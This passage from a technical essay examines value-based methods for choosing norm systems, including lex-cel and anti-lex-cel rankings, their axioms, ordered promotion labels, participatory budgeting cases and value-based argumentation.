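One element dominates another if it has more features in some class and the two have equally many in every more preferred class. To compare two sets, the decision maker ranks the elements of each from best to worst and compares them pair by pair in that order. In the first pair that differs, the set with the dominant element dominates the other set. If no pair differs, the larger set dominates. A solution is a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates. Serramia and colleagues prove that lex-cel followed by anti-lex-cel produces exactly this order. All solutions contain the same number of elements.

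One example is a school with three scholarships and eight candidates. Academic excellence is the most important feature, good behaviour and helping the staff tie for second place, and punctuality comes last. The students belong to two groups, and each group must receive at least one scholarship.

| Students | Group | Excellence | Behaviour and helping | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | first | 1 | 2 | 1 |
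| s1 | first | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s4, s7 | first, second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s3, s5 | first, second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| s8 | second | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| s6 | second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two best students, s2 and s1, are both in the first group. Students s4 and s7 have equal profiles, and s7 gets the third scholarship because the second group must receive one.

Element excellence suits a scholarship committee, which wants to reward the best individuals. Serramia and colleagues also mention prizes, admissions and committees, and say that how well their notion of dominance suits a problem depends strongly on the context. Element excellence is a less obvious fit for norm systems, because a legislature cares about what its rules achieve together, and ten modest rules that serve the top value may achieve more than one outstanding rule.

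The 2021 paper contains a second border example, in which the two methods agree. A permission to cross the border and a prohibition on scanning baggage promote free movement, while an obligation to show a passport and an obligation to scan baggage promote safety. The permission to cross is incompatible with the passport obligation, and the prohibition on scanning is incompatible with the obligation to scan. When free movement ranks above safety, the ordinal method selects the two norms that promote free movement. The 2017 utilities select the same pair, which scores 4 against 2 for the safety norms. The methods disagree only when enough norms promote the lower-ranked value to make up for its lower weight.

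Tied values also give a more balanced result here than in the seven-norm example, where the tie left only safety norms. Four systems share first place, and two of them are mixed. One combines free crossing with baggage scans, and the other has passport checks without scans. The official ranks the values equally in both examples, so the difference comes entirely from the candidate norms and the relations between them.

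### What a yes or no leaves out

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not represent how strongly a norm promotes a value. A glance at an ID card and a thorough security check each count as one norm for safety. The decision maker also has to decide how much a norm must do for a value to count as promoting it, and that decision matters a great deal because the comparison is lexicographic.

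The second border example illustrates the risk. Suppose the official, who ranks free movement first, notices that scanned baggage passes slightly faster through the next airport, and records that scanning promotes free movement as well as safety. Scanning now has the profile (1, 1), which ranks above the (1, 0) of the prohibition on scanning. The best sound system becomes free crossing with compulsory scans, so one borderline judgment has turned a prohibition into an obligation. With degrees, the official could enter 0.1 for the effect on free movement. Scanning would then score 1.2 on the 2017 utilities, against 2 for the prohibition, and would remain prohibited.

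The method still does not account for demotion, and Serramia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that including it would require reformulating the whole problem. Without it, the method adds every norm that promotes a value and keeps the system sound, whatever else the norm does. A country that ranks free movement first might consider closing the border at night for the sake of people who live nearby. If quiet is one of the values, even the lowest-ranked, adding the closure improves the profile of any system. The designer can prevent this by recording the closure and free crossing as mutually exclusive. This works for a closed border, but two norms are either exclusive or not, so the designer would have to treat a minor delay as a complete obstacle or ignore it. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros replaces the yes or no with ordered labels for degrees of promotion and demotion.

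The third limit is that the method uses only the features of individual candidates, so it misses properties that belong to a set as a whole. Serramia and colleagues give the example of gender balance, which is a property of a committee and not of any one candidate. Sets of norms have such properties too. A duty to fill in a customs form and a duty on officers to read the forms may each do little for safety alone but a good deal together. Because the function f records what each norm promotes by itself, the decision maker must either credit both norms with promoting safety, even when only one is in force, or credit neither. A designer can turn some properties of sets into feasibility conditions, as the school did when it required a scholarship for each group. Every feasible set must then meet the condition, and the method cannot weigh it against the values.

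## Why this ranking rule rather than another

An order over values can produce many different orders over norm systems, so the choice of lex-cel and anti-lex-cel needs a defence. Social choice theorists usually defend a rule by listing properties, called axioms, that a good rule should have and proving that only one rule has them all. A designer who dislikes the rule's results can then look for the axiom responsible and ask whether it suits norms.

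### Four axioms for lex-cel

Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti proved in 2019 that lex-cel is the only ranking rule that satisfies a set of four axioms. The earlier ranking of three workers' teams can illustrate these axioms. Let x, y and z now stand for norms, and suppose an official has ranked the norm systems they can form, from best to worst: {x, y, z}, {x}, {y, z}, {x, y}, {y}, {x, z}, {z}. As before, lex-cel ranks x above y and y above z.

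*Neutrality* means that names do not affect the ranking. If the official swapped x and y throughout, so that {y} came second and {x, z} third, y would have to rank above x.

*Coalitional anonymity* means that the comparison of x and y depends only on where the systems with exactly one of them rank, whatever else those systems contain. Going down the official's ranking and skipping systems with both or neither gives the sequence x, y, y, x. The ranking {x, z}, {y, z}, {x, y, z}, {x, y}, {y}, {z}, {x} gives the same sequence, so a rule with this property must compare x and y in the same way in both rankings, even though {x} is second in the official's ranking and last in this one.

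*Monotonicity* determines how ties are broken. Suppose the official ties {x} with {y, z}, and {y} with {x, z}, so that x and y are tied in the resulting ranking. If {x, z} then moves ahead of {y}, x must rank above y.

*Independence of the worst set* requires a strict preference between two norms to survive changes at the bottom of the ranking of systems. Suppose {y}, {x, z} and {z} tie for last place, and norm x ranks above y because {x} comes second. If the official later breaks the tie, x must still rank above y, whatever the new order of the three systems.

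### Other ways to rank single norms

The dual of lex-cel starts from the worst systems and ranks the norm that appears in them less often higher. Ceteris paribus majority compares two norms with everything else held equal. *Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) describes it as a set of contests in which {x} competes with {y}, {x, z} competes with {y, z}, and the norm with more wins ranks higher. The ordinal Banzhaf index counts how often adding a norm raises a system in the ranking, minus how often it lowers one.

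*Independence Axioms in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2025) describes two simpler rules. Plurality counts only a norm's appearances in the top class. The intersection initial segment rule counts how many consecutive classes, starting from the top, have the norm in every system. The six rules give five different results when applied to the official's ranking.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
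| Lex-cel | x, then y, then z |
| Dual of lex-cel | y, then x, then z |
| Ceteris paribus majority | y above z, x tied with both |
| Ordinal Banzhaf index | x, then y and z tied |
| Plurality | all three tied |
| Intersection initial segment | x, then y and z tied |

The majority result is not a ranking, because x ties with two norms that do not tie with each other. Anti-lex-cel has to sort the norms into classes, so it could not use this result.

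Ceteris paribus majority also fails on the seven-norm border example. With free movement first, the 2020 method ranks {n1} at the top, the set of six safety norms second and all other systems at the bottom. Norm n1 beats n2 when each stands alone, but n2 beats n1 when each joins the other five safety norms. Each wins once, and the same happens if safety ranks first. All seven norms therefore tie, and the country gets three safety checks whichever value it prefers. The ordinal Banzhaf index also ties them, because each norm raises one system and lowers one. Both rules ignore how high a system ranks, which is how the method represents the order of the values.

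The dual of lex-cel agrees with lex-cel in the border example but suits the 2021 method badly, because that method counts promoted values directly. If quiet is the lowest value, the dual would rank a norm that promotes both free movement and quiet below one that promotes only free movement. Aleandri and colleagues associate the dual with decisions meant to punish mediocrity, but the least preferred value is still a value, so promoting it is not a fault.

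### Which axioms do the work

Newer theorems derive lex-cel from other axioms, which helps show what it depends on. Aleandri and colleagues keep coalitional anonymity and independence of the worst set, but replace the other two axioms with symmetry and strict desirability. Symmetry requires two perfectly interchangeable items to tie. Strict desirability requires x to rank above y if replacing y with x never lowers a group's rank and sometimes raises it.

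Their example is a legislature with two houses and three parties. Parties 1 and 3 together have a majority in both houses, while party 2 with either of them has a majority only in the lower house. Strict desirability therefore ranks parties 1 and 3 above party 2, as do lex-cel and ceteris paribus majority. The rules can rank two items differently only when some comparisons favour one item and some favour the other.

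Strict desirability and symmetry are hard to object to, but they don't settle which rule to use. Aleandri and colleagues get the dual of lex-cel by changing only one axiom, independence of the worst set, so that a strict preference survives changes within the best class instead of the worst. They get ceteris paribus majority from strict desirability, neutrality and two other axioms, one of which makes every like-for-like comparison count equally. Lex-cel's preference for excellence therefore comes from independence of the worst set, which someone who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes has no reason to accept.

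Suzuki and colleagues' 2025 theorem requires only three axioms. The first is independence of the worst set, which they keep. The second says that if groups fall into just two classes, an item in every top group must outrank an item missing from at least one. The third makes lex-cel depend on how often items appear, by requiring that moving a batch of groups between classes not change how x and y rank against each other if both appear in the batch equally often.

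All these theorems assume a ranking of every possible group. The 2020 method meets that condition only through its artificial bottom class. The 2021 method in effect ranks only one group per value, the norms that promote it. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2026) show in *Consistencies in Social Ranking* that lex-cel violates independence of the worst set when the ranking is incomplete in this way.

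Their counterexample can be restated in terms of norms. Suppose safety ranks first, with free movement, privacy and quiet tied below it. Norm a promotes privacy and quiet, and norm b promotes free movement. Lex-cel ranks a above b because a promotes two of the tied values and b only one. If the society then decides that free movement matters more than privacy and quiet, b moves above a. The society would want this reversal, since it has changed its mind about the values. The axiom is therefore unsuitable for values, and the 2019 theorem does not justify the 2021 method.

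The 2026 paper supplies a better justification. With at least three norms, and no two values promoted by exactly the same norms, its theorem covers the 2021 method. In terms of norms and values, lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies these six axioms:

- *Neutrality*: the names of the norms do not matter.
- *Weak coalitional anonymity*: a comparison of two norms depends only on the places of the values they promote, and not on which other norms promote those values.
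- *Priority of the top class*: if the values fall into two classes, a norm that promotes something in the upper class outranks a norm that promotes nothing there.
- *Concatenation consistency*: if a norm does at least as well as another on two separate lists of values, it also does so when one list is placed wholly above the other, and strictly better if it was strictly better on either list.
- *Top-aligned consistency*: the same holds when the two lists are merged class by class, starting from the top.
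- *Independence of added values*: new values at the bottom cannot overturn a strict preference between two norms.

Anyone who wants many lesser gains to outweigh a greater one will reject priority of the top class, because that axiom alone rules out such compensation. Suzuki and colleagues try to show that no axiom is redundant by naming, for each one, a rule that violates only that axiom. For independence of added values, they name a rule that counts all the values a norm promotes and breaks ties with lex-cel. That rule also violates priority of the top class, because it ranks a norm that promotes two lesser values above a norm that promotes one greater value.

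Suzuki and colleagues give two other rules that are plausible ways to rank norms, although they introduce one of them only for the proof. *Split lex-cel* violates weak coalitional anonymity by dividing the credit for a value equally among the norms that promote it, so a norm gains more from serving a value that few others serve. In the border example with tied values, n1 gets full credit for free movement and each safety norm gets one sixth. Norm n1 then ranks first and the border opens, whereas lex-cel ties all seven norms and leads to three checks. A designer could reasonably want to credit n1 for being the only norm that serves free movement, but weak coalitional anonymity forbids it.

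*Sign lex-cel* violates top-aligned consistency. It records only whether a norm promotes any value in each class, not how many. This makes it less sensitive to how the society words its values. If a society splits privacy into data privacy and bodily privacy and ranks the two equally, a norm that serves both gains a point under lex-cel but not under sign lex-cel. But sign lex-cel cannot distinguish a norm that serves five equally important values from one that serves only one of them.

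### Four axioms for anti-lex-cel

Serramia and colleagues give anti-lex-cel its own axiomatic defence. Suppose a decision maker prefers norm a to norm b and norm b to norm c.

- *Simple dominance*: {a} must rank above {b}, and {b} above {c}.
- *Neutrality*: if a and b exchange places in the ranking of norms, they also exchange places in the ranking of systems.
- *Size monotonicity*: if one system is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better. Since {a} is at least as good as itself, {a, c} must rank above {a}.
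- *Independence of the worst elements*: if one system is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that are all less preferred than every norm in the first. Since {a} ranks above {b}, it must also rank above {b, c}.

Serramia and colleagues prove that only anti-lex-cel satisfies all four. The proof has three steps:

1. Two systems with equally many norms from each class must tie. Exchanging the norms in which they differ, class by class, turns each system into the other without changing the ranking of norms, so neutrality allows neither to be better.
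2. A single norm outranks any set of less preferred norms. Simple dominance puts it above one of them, and independence of the worst elements lets the others join.
3. Now take two systems, Ω and Ω′, and find the most preferred class in which their numbers differ. Say Ω has more norms there. If Ω′ has no norms in that class or above, one norm from Ω beats all of Ω′ by step 2, and the rest of Ω only adds to the lead. Otherwise, set aside all norms below that class. Without its surplus norms, Ω would tie with Ω′ by step 1, so with them it ranks higher, by size monotonicity. Returning the lower norms to Ω′ cannot close the gap, by independence of the worst elements, and returning them to Ω widens it.

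The published proof returns the lower norms to Ω first. Independence of the worst elements may then no longer apply, because Ω may contain norms that are no better than those returning to Ω′. Reversing the order, as above, fixes the proof.

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, as these rules show.

| Axiom violated | Rule that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Simple dominance | Anti-lex-cel, except that if no norms are tied, the two least preferred norms count as equal when each stands alone |
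| Neutrality | Anti-lex-cel, after moving one favoured norm ahead of those tied with it |
| Size monotonicity | Compare only the best class of norms that each system contains |
| Independence of the worst elements | The larger system wins, and only single norms are compared by preference |

The last two rules come from Serramia and colleagues, but their first two rules need the repairs shown here. The rule they use to violate simple dominance ties all systems that contain a single norm. With the norms above, it puts {a} above {b, c} and {b, c} above {b}, yet ties {a} with {b}, so the result is not a ranking. The rule they use to violate neutrality favours one norm only when two systems have equal profiles. If a and b are tied and a is the favourite, this rule ranks {a} above {b} but below {b, c}, so it also violates independence of the worst elements.

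Neutrality causes two problems when applied to norms. It makes an obligation and a permission interchangeable if they have the same place in the ranking of norms, even though the obligation demands more of people. It also makes two tied norms equally good additions to any system, even one in which the first would duplicate an existing rule's effect and the second would complete it.

### Other ways to rank norm systems

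Four older rules also turn an order of items into an order of sets. Maxmin compares the best items of two sets and, if these are the same, the worst. Minmax compares the worst items first and then the best. Leximax compares the best items, then the second best and so on. If one set runs out before any difference appears, leximax prefers the smaller set. Leximin works upwards from the worst items and prefers the larger set if one runs out before any difference appears.

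| Rule | Order of the systems formed from a, b and c, best first |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} tied with {a, b, c}, {b}, {b, c}, {c} |
| Minmax | {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {a, c} tied with {a, b, c}, {b, c}, {c} |
| Leximax | {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, c}, {b}, {b, c}, {c} |
| Leximin | {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}, {b, c}, {c} |
| Anti-lex-cel | {a, b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a}, {b, c}, {b}, {c} |

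Serramia and colleagues reject these rules because all four assume that no items are tied, and because maxmin and minmax depend only on the extremes. The table suggests a stronger objection, which is that all four rules would always lead a legislature to enact only its single best norm. They all rank {a} first, and removing norms from a sound system never makes it unsound.

They differ when something prevents that choice. Suppose there is a fourth norm d, less preferred than c, and the legislature must choose between {a, d} and {b, c}. Maxmin, leximax and anti-lex-cel choose {a, d} because it contains the best norm, while minmax and leximin choose {b, c} because it avoids the worst. Avoiding the worst makes sense for a committee, where one incompetent member can do damage, and Serramia and colleagues mention avoiding incompetence as an alternative goal. It makes less sense for norms if every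 candidate norm does some good, as their model assumes.

### Are more norms always better?

When no norms are tied, leximax satisfies every axiom of anti-lex-cel except size monotonicity. The two rules compare systems in the same way until one system runs out of norms. Leximax then prefers the smaller system, while anti-lex-cel prefers the larger. Whether a legislature should enact one norm or as many as it can therefore depends only on whether it accepts size monotonicity.

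This axiom is more natural for ranking sets of options than sets of norms. For norms without ties, Serramia and colleagues show that anti-lex-cel gives the same ranking that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu characterised in 1994 for opportunity sets, which are sets of options open to a person. A person can ignore an extra option, so it is reasonable to say that a larger set is better, but an extra obligation or prohibition takes options away.

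If a duty on travellers to answer a questionnaire about their trip promotes public knowledge, the lowest-ranked value, and conflicts with no other norm, anti-lex-cel adds it to the border rules. It would also add ten more questionnaires on other subjects. Serramia and colleagues can reply that a questionnaire whose burden outweighs its benefit should never have been a candidate. But a questionnaire that is worth answering on its own may not be worth answering after ten others, because the demands on people's time and attention add up, and a test of each norm by itself cannot detect this.

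A designer could cap the number of norms and then use anti-lex-cel to find the best sound system within the cap, but the order of the values doesn't determine what the cap should be.

Another remedy leaves the method unchanged. For every burdensome duty, the designer can add a permission to skip it, record the two as mutually exclusive, and list the permission as promoting a value such as freedom from burdens. The method then enacts one norm from each pair, so the size of the system no longer matters. If safety ranks above freedom from burdens, and freedom from burdens above public knowledge, travellers must pass the security check but may skip the questionnaires. This remedy doubles the number of candidates for burdensome duties, and it still lets any duty that promotes safety, however slightly, override freedom from burdens.

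## The case for ordered labels of support and harm

The yes-or-no methods cannot directly record that a duty does some harm, so they need devices such as pairing every burdensome duty with a permission to skip it. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the decision maker label each pair of norm and value, using labels such as "strongly promotes", "promotes", "neutral", "demotes" or "strongly demotes". The labels are ordered from best to worst but have no numerical values. An official can therefore record that a passport check hinders free movement less than a closed border does, without choosing a number for either.

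### From labels to a ranking of norms

Each label has a sign, which is positive, negative or zero, and a strength, which is the number of steps between it and the neutral label. "Promotes" has strength 1, while "strongly promotes" and "strongly demotes" both have strength 2 but opposite signs. Serramia and colleagues require a symmetric label system, in which every positive label has a negative counterpart of the same strength.

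Their ranking rule, multi-criteria lex-cel, builds a profile for each norm from its net alignment. For a norm n, a class K of equally ranked values and a strength s:

na(n, K, s) = (number of values in K that n promotes with strength s) − (number of values in K that n demotes with strength s)

The profile lists these numbers by class, from the most preferred values to the least, and within each class from the strongest labels to the weakest. The rule then compares profiles lexicographically.

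The paper's example has five elements, which can stand for norms, and four criteria, which can stand for values. Criterion c1 ranks first, and c2, c3 and c4 tie below it. Two signs mark a strong effect, and one sign marks a mild effect.

| Norm | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | Profile on c1 | Profile on c2, c3 and c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −− | ++ | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x2 | + | + | − | − | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
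| x3 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | − | −− | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| x5 | 0 | 0 | ++ | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Norm x1 comes last because it strongly harms the top value, c1, and its strong benefit to c2 cannot make up for that. Norms x2 and x3 both mildly promote c1, so they rank above x4 and x5, which do not promote it. The order within each pair depends on the lower class. One of x2's two mild harms cancels its mild benefit to c2, but the other remains, so x2 ranks below x3. Norm x5 ranks above x4. The full order is x3, x2, x5, x4, x1.

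This order depends on comparing classes before strengths. If the rule compared all the strong labels before the mild ones, x5 would move from third place to first, since it alone has a strong benefit and no strong harm. When classes are compared first, a mild benefit to the top value outweighs strong harm to any number of lower values.

### Removing harmful norms

The earlier ordinal methods assumed that every candidate norm was beneficial. With labels, the method can check this by comparing each norm with an imaginary norm that is neutral towards every value and so has only zeros in its profile. A norm is beneficial if it ranks above the neutral norm. The method keeps only the beneficial norms, which in the example would be x3, x2 and x5, and applies anti-lex-cel to them.

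Ordered labels solve several of the problems with yes-or-no labels. Closing the border at night for the sake of quiet strongly demotes free movement, so the method discards the closure if free movement is the top value. It also discards a compulsory questionnaire that burdens people if the society ranks freedom from burdens above public knowledge. In the baggage example, an official can record that scanning mildly promotes free movement while a ban on scanning strongly promotes it, so the ban stays ahead.

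The method still evaluates each norm separately, so it misses burdens that build up across norms, such as the delays from a long series of safety checks.

### How the rule extends lex-cel

Lex-cel starts from a ranking of groups, and multi-criteria lex-cel from a ranking of criteria. Serramia and colleagues connect the two by turning each group into a criterion with the same place in the ranking. An item gets the label "promotes" for every group it belongs to and "neutral" for the rest. With only one strength of promotion and no negative labels, an item's net alignment for a class is the number of groups in that class that contain it. Lex-cel counts the same number, so the two rules give the same ranking. The reverse translation fails because group membership can't represent harm or degrees of promotion.

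By the same reasoning, multi-criteria lex-cel reproduces the 2021 yes-or-no method when the decision maker uses only "promotes" and "neutral". The axiomatic case for lex-cel does not extend to the multi-criteria version, because the axioms do not cover negative labels or strengths. Serramia and colleagues leave an axiomatic defence to future work and expect it to need properties that classic social choice theory lacks.

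### A hospital's admission rules

Serramia and colleagues compare their method with two of its predecessors, using the example of a hospital that ranks the right to life and medical care above austerity. The hospital has four candidate norms.

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Degrees for the numerical method | Value promoted in the yes-or-no method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit admission of everybody | ++ | −− | 1 and −1 | right to life |
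| Permit admission of the young | + | − | 0.7 and −0.2 | right to life |
| Prohibit admission of everybody | −− | ++ | −1 and 1 | austerity |
| Prohibit admission of the elderly | −− | ++ | −0.8 and 0.8 | austerity |

With labels, both prohibitions rank below the neutral norm, and admitting everybody ranks above admitting the young. Enacting both permissions would be redundant, so the method enacts only the permission to admit everybody. The paper's formal definition of soundness and its integer program both omit the rule against enacting a norm together with its ancestor, so a designer who copies either should add it.

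The yes-or-no method admits the young and turns away the elderly. It cannot record that turning away the elderly harms the right to life, so it counts the prohibition only as a gain for austerity. Negative labels alone would prevent this result, but without degrees of strength, admitting everybody would tie with admitting only the young.

The 2018 numerical method permits admission of the young and makes no rule for the elderly. Serramia and colleagues set its random amounts to 0.5, which gives the right to life a weight of 1 and austerity a weight of 0.5. Admitting everybody then scores 0.5 and admitting the young scores 0.6. (The paper prints −1.5 and −1.2 for the two prohibitions, where the formula gives −0.5 and −0.4, but this does not affect the choice.)

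They take this result as evidence against numerical utilities, but it comes from the choice of weights. With the same degrees, admitting everybody scores higher once the right to life has more than 8/3 times the weight of austerity. Few people who rank a right to life above austerity would give it only twice the weight. The example shows the danger of letting a formula choose the weights, which the labels avoid because their result holds whatever the weights are.

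### Choosing city projects by value

Norm selection has the same structure as participatory budgeting, in which citizens propose and vote on projects for a city to fund. Barcelona funded 76 of 184 proposals with a budget of €30 million, but only about 4% of citizens took part. Serramia and colleagues suggest that the values of the whole population might guide the choice better than the votes of a few.

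They illustrate this with ten of the funded projects and an imaginary budget of €2.5 million. The usual procedure funds projects in order of votes until the next one would exceed the budget, which here means funding only a park and a sports ground. They then suppose that opinion polls put green spaces first, followed by pacification (calming traffic in streets and squares), culture, mobility, monuments and sport. Multi-criteria lex-cel ranks the projects using this order, and a solver selects eight of them, leaving out the sports ground and a bicycle lane.

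The order of the values contributes nothing to the clear improvement that the eight projects appear to offer. They received 18,109 votes in total, against 6,241 for the first two, and no other affordable selection has more, so a solver that maximised votes would choose the same eight. The example doesn't test the labels either, because the city linked each project to a single area and recorded no harm.

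*Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024) used more data and combined values with votes. It covered all ten districts of Barcelona, and Warsaw's 2021 budget for its 18 districts and for the city as a whole. It returned to numbers, weighting each value by its share of the city's spending on the areas the researchers had linked to values. In Barcelona this gave social welfare 0.195, equality 0.190, security 0.181 and healthcare 0.012. A project scored 1 for each value linked to its category and 0 for the others, and its alignment was the weighted sum of these scores.

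Spending is a doubtful measure of what a government values. A city may spend little on healthcare because another level of government runs the hospitals. The scores also don't depend on the size of a project. In the Sants district, a pedestrianisation costing €200,000 and a square redevelopment costing €1.3 million have the same alignment, so maximising alignment within a budget favours cheap projects.

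To combine the two goals, Serramia and colleagues first find the Pareto front. This is the set of affordable selections that no other selection beats on votes or alignment without doing worse on the other. They then use two rules from bargaining theory, treating citizens and government as the two parties:

- The Nash rule picks the selection with the highest product of total votes and total alignment. Changing the units of either total does not affect the choice.
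- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule imagines an ideal point with the highest achievable votes and the highest achievable alignment. It picks the selection closest to the straight line from zero to that point. Serramia and colleagues apply it only to the Pareto front, because with a finite number of selections the original rule can choose one that is worse on one goal and no better on the other.

They prefer Nash in most cases, and Kalai–Smorodinsky if citizens can add proposals during the process, because a better set of proposals then leads to a better outcome. They avoid weighting and adding the two goals because this can miss some selections on the Pareto front.

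The table shows the results as percentages of the highest achievable votes and alignment.

| Selection | Votes | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sants: the city's actual choice | 60.4 | 24 |
| Sants: highest votes | 100 | 86.6 |
| Sants: Nash | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| Sants: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 90.1 | 95.2 |
| Sants: highest alignment | 85.9 | 100 |
| Barcelona average: Nash | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Barcelona average: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7 | 97.3 |
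| Warsaw average: Nash | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| Warsaw average: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7 | 96.7 |

In Sants, the Nash rule makes only one change to the selection with the most votes, replacing a traffic-calmed "superblock" with a pedestrianisation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also drops the most popular project, a park improvement with 3,351 votes, in favour of changing rooms and a street reform, which together received 1,601 votes. The rules usually agree more closely than they do in Sants, and in most districts of Barcelona they choose the same projects.

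Serramia and colleagues conclude that a government can consider its values without overriding the voters. The averages support this for these two cities, where citizens often voted for projects in the areas where the government spends most. But most of the gain over current practice again comes from using a solver. In Sants, maximising votes alone raises alignment from 24% to 86.6%, and the Nash rule adds only about four more percentage points.

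The return to numbers also points to a limit of the labels. A ranking of selections by value would be enough to define a Pareto front, but it provides neither the total that is multiplied by the votes in the Nash rule nor the distances used in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A designer needs cardinal information about the values to trade them against votes by either rule.

### What the labels assume

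The labels have no numerical values, but the method still subtracts the number of harms from the number of benefits, so one strong harm exactly cancels one strong benefit. The order of the labels does not justify this. Two officials can agree that "strongly promotes" is better than "promotes" and that "strongly demotes" is worse than "demotes", but disagree about whether a strong harm matters about as much as a strong benefit or far more.

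Suppose the hospital ranks the right to life and austerity equally. Each of the four norms then has one benefit and one harm of the same strength, so all four profiles contain only zeros. The method discards every norm, which leaves the hospital with no admission rules. It treats the norm of admitting everybody, which has large effects on both values, like a norm that affects neither.

*On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2014) studies decisions in which people can say only roughly how important each pro and con is. It explicitly assumes a common scale of importance for pros and cons, and insists that nobody can weigh them against each other without one. In one example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has one strong pro (beautiful landscapes) and two strong cons (a high price and an airline with a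 bad reputation). The second has three weak pros (a tennis court, a pool and a disco) and one strong con (it is in an undemocratic region).

If all these features belong to one class, net alignment gives the first holiday the profile (−1, 0) and the second (−1, 3), so Luc chooses the second. The landscapes cancel one of the first holiday's strong cons, so the two holidays tie on strong features, and the second is better because of its tennis court, pool and disco. Dubois and colleagues also describe a rule without cancellation, which compares the options' most important pros and, separately, their most important cons. It prefers an option that is better on one comparison and no worse on the other. Under this rule Luc chooses the first holiday, because landscapes are a stronger pro than a tennis court and both options have a strong con.

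The rule without cancellation assumes less but often can't rank two options. For example, Lucy, who is short of money, can stay at home or accept a free stay at her brother's magnificent estate with a mildly annoying sister-in-law. The estate has the stronger pro but also the worse con, so the rule doesn't rank either option above the other. With a common scale for pros and cons, the estate ranks higher because its strong pro outweighs its mild con. Norm selection can't leave such gaps, because anti-lex-cel requires a ranking that compares every pair of norms.

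Dubois and colleagues' most refined rule also counts features of equal strength and cancels pros against cons. They show that this rule is a special case of cumulative prospect theory, a numerical model of choice that subtracts the importance of an option's negative features from that of its positive ones.

Serramia and colleagues defend their labels by comparing them to the Likert scale, a survey format that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They hold that attitudes to any object vary along a single dimension from negative to positive. They consider labels simpler to assign than numerical degrees and less prone to bias, though they did not test this on decision makers. A single dimension would explain why benefits and harms can share a scale, but the steps on either side of neutral could still differ in size.

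They also defend the rule that strong labels always override mild ones within a class. It prevents any number of moderate benefits from balancing one strong effect, and so rewards excellence. They accept, however, that this hierarchy depends on the application. Serramia Amoros notes that analysts of multi-criteria decisions leave it to the decision maker to choose whether good performance on one criterion may compensate for bad performance on another. In multi-criteria lex-cel, that choice is fixed in advance. Within a class, effects of the same strength can fully compensate for each other, but effects of different strengths cannot compensate for each other at all.

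The number of labels can therefore also change whether the method discards a norm. Suppose a norm promotes two values and harms a third, all equally ranked. With only the labels "promotes", "neutral" and "demotes", its profile is (1) and the norm is beneficial. If the designer adds strong labels, and the benefits are mild but the harm is strong, the profile becomes (−1, 2) and the method discards the norm.

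The matching of benefits with harms is easier to fix. Serramia and colleagues make a lopsided label system symmetric by adding unused labels, and they say this loses no generality. But the position of an added label matters. An official might have the labels "promotes", "neutral", "demotes" and "strongly demotes". Adding an unused label above "promotes" matches "promotes" with "demotes", while adding it just above "neutral" matches "promotes" with "strongly demotes". A norm that promotes one value and demotes an equally ranked one is then neutral in the first case and beneficial in the second.

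A designer can use this freedom by asking the official to rank the effects by importance, benefits and harms together. If the official ranks them strong harm, strong benefit, mild harm, mild benefit, the designer can give them strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 and fill the gaps with unused labels. No benefit then cancels a harm unless the official has called them equally important. When the hospital's two values tie, all four norms now rank below the neutral norm because each one's harm is more important than its benefit. The hospital still has no admission rules, but the reason is now the official's judgement that harms matter more. An official who put strong benefits first would instead have three norms tied for first place: admitting everybody, admitting nobody and turning away the elderly.

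## The case for partial orders and argument

Every ordinal method described so far requires the decision maker to rank all the values. An official who puts safety above quiet may still have no settled view on how safety compares with free movement. Or the official may think safety matters more during an epidemic and free movement matters more in ordinary years. A complete ranking forces the official to declare either a preference or a tie, even though the official may hold neither view. Critics of complete rankings would accept a partial order, which leaves such pairs uncompared, and settle particular questions by argument.

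### Arguments and audiences

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung modelled a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In his model an attack fails only if another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* deals with disagreements about what to do, where often neither side can prove the other wrong. Following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, he holds that an argument's strength in such cases depends on the social values it advances.

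Value-based argumentation adds this idea to Dung's model. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based argumentation* (2021), each argument promotes a value, and each audience has its own order over the values. Whether an attack succeeds depends on that order:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's

An attack succeeds if both arguments are for the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. An audience can accept a set of arguments if no member defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. The audience accepts as many arguments as it can under these conditions.

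The table applies this to the border, with one new norm about luggage.

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Free movement first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit everyone to cross freely, because people should be able to travel | free movement | B | accepted | rejected |
| B: oblige everyone to pass a security check, because it keeps weapons out | safety | A | rejected | accepted |
| C: prohibit leaving luggage unattended, because a bag may hide a bomb | safety | none | accepted | accepted |
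| D: the luggage rule slows travellers down | free movement | C | rejected | rejected |
| E: unattended bags close the whole hall, so the rule saves time overall | free movement | D | accepted | accepted |

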